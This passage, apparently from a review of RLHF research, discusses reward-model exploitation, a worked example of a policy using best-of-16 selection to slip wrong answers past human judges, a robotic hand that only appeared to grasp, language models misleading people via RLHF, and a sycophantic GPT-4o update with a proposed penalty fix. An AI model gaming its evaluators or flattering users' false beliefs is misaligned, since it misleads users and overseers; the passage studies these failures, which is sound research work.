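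This compares all-human with all-automatic labels. None of the experiments described here varies the human share of a mixture and measures the true reward as optimisation increases. The tests of DB-DPO, which varied the share of trusted labels, compared only finished policies. The claim that a higher human share makes a policy less likely to exploit its reward model is therefore an inference from the algebra of mixtures, which shows how human labels can shrink a bias, and from experiments showing that training amplifies whatever bias remains. Testing it directly would mean training policies on several mixtures, stopping each at several distances, and having people who supplied none of the labels judge the results.

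Those judges would need to be careful, because a policy can also learn to exploit the people who judge it. Suppose a policy can answer 60% of questions correctly, and people catch 90% of its wrong answers on the rest. They approve 64% of its answers. Now suppose the policy writes 16 answers to each question and keeps one that people would approve, if there is one. On the questions it can't answer, at least one wrong answer gets past them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, if their mistakes are independent. Approval rises to about 93%, but the policy still answers only 60% of the questions correctly. Choosing answers with a reward model that copied these people perfectly would have the same effect.

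Gao and colleagues note that their method can't detect this problem because it treats the labels as correct. They mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), which *Aligning to Illusions* cites, reports a similar effect in language models.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose their mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. People objected to only 9% of these swaps, and some wrote a justification based on the rejected response. Their original choices may have been sound, but a written reason is weak evidence that a label records what the annotator meant.

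The best-known case of human approval producing a worse model is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in 2025. User ratings played a part in the update, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. User ratings are human judgments, though they usually concern a single response instead of a pair, and a user who holds a false belief is unlikely to mark down an answer that agrees with it. OpenAI's account of its own product includes no controlled comparison, so it can't show how much of the change came from the ratings.

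Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't depend on better labels. They subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep the policy from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would produce among all policies that meet this condition. To apply the correction, a developer needs a reliable way to tell whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it.
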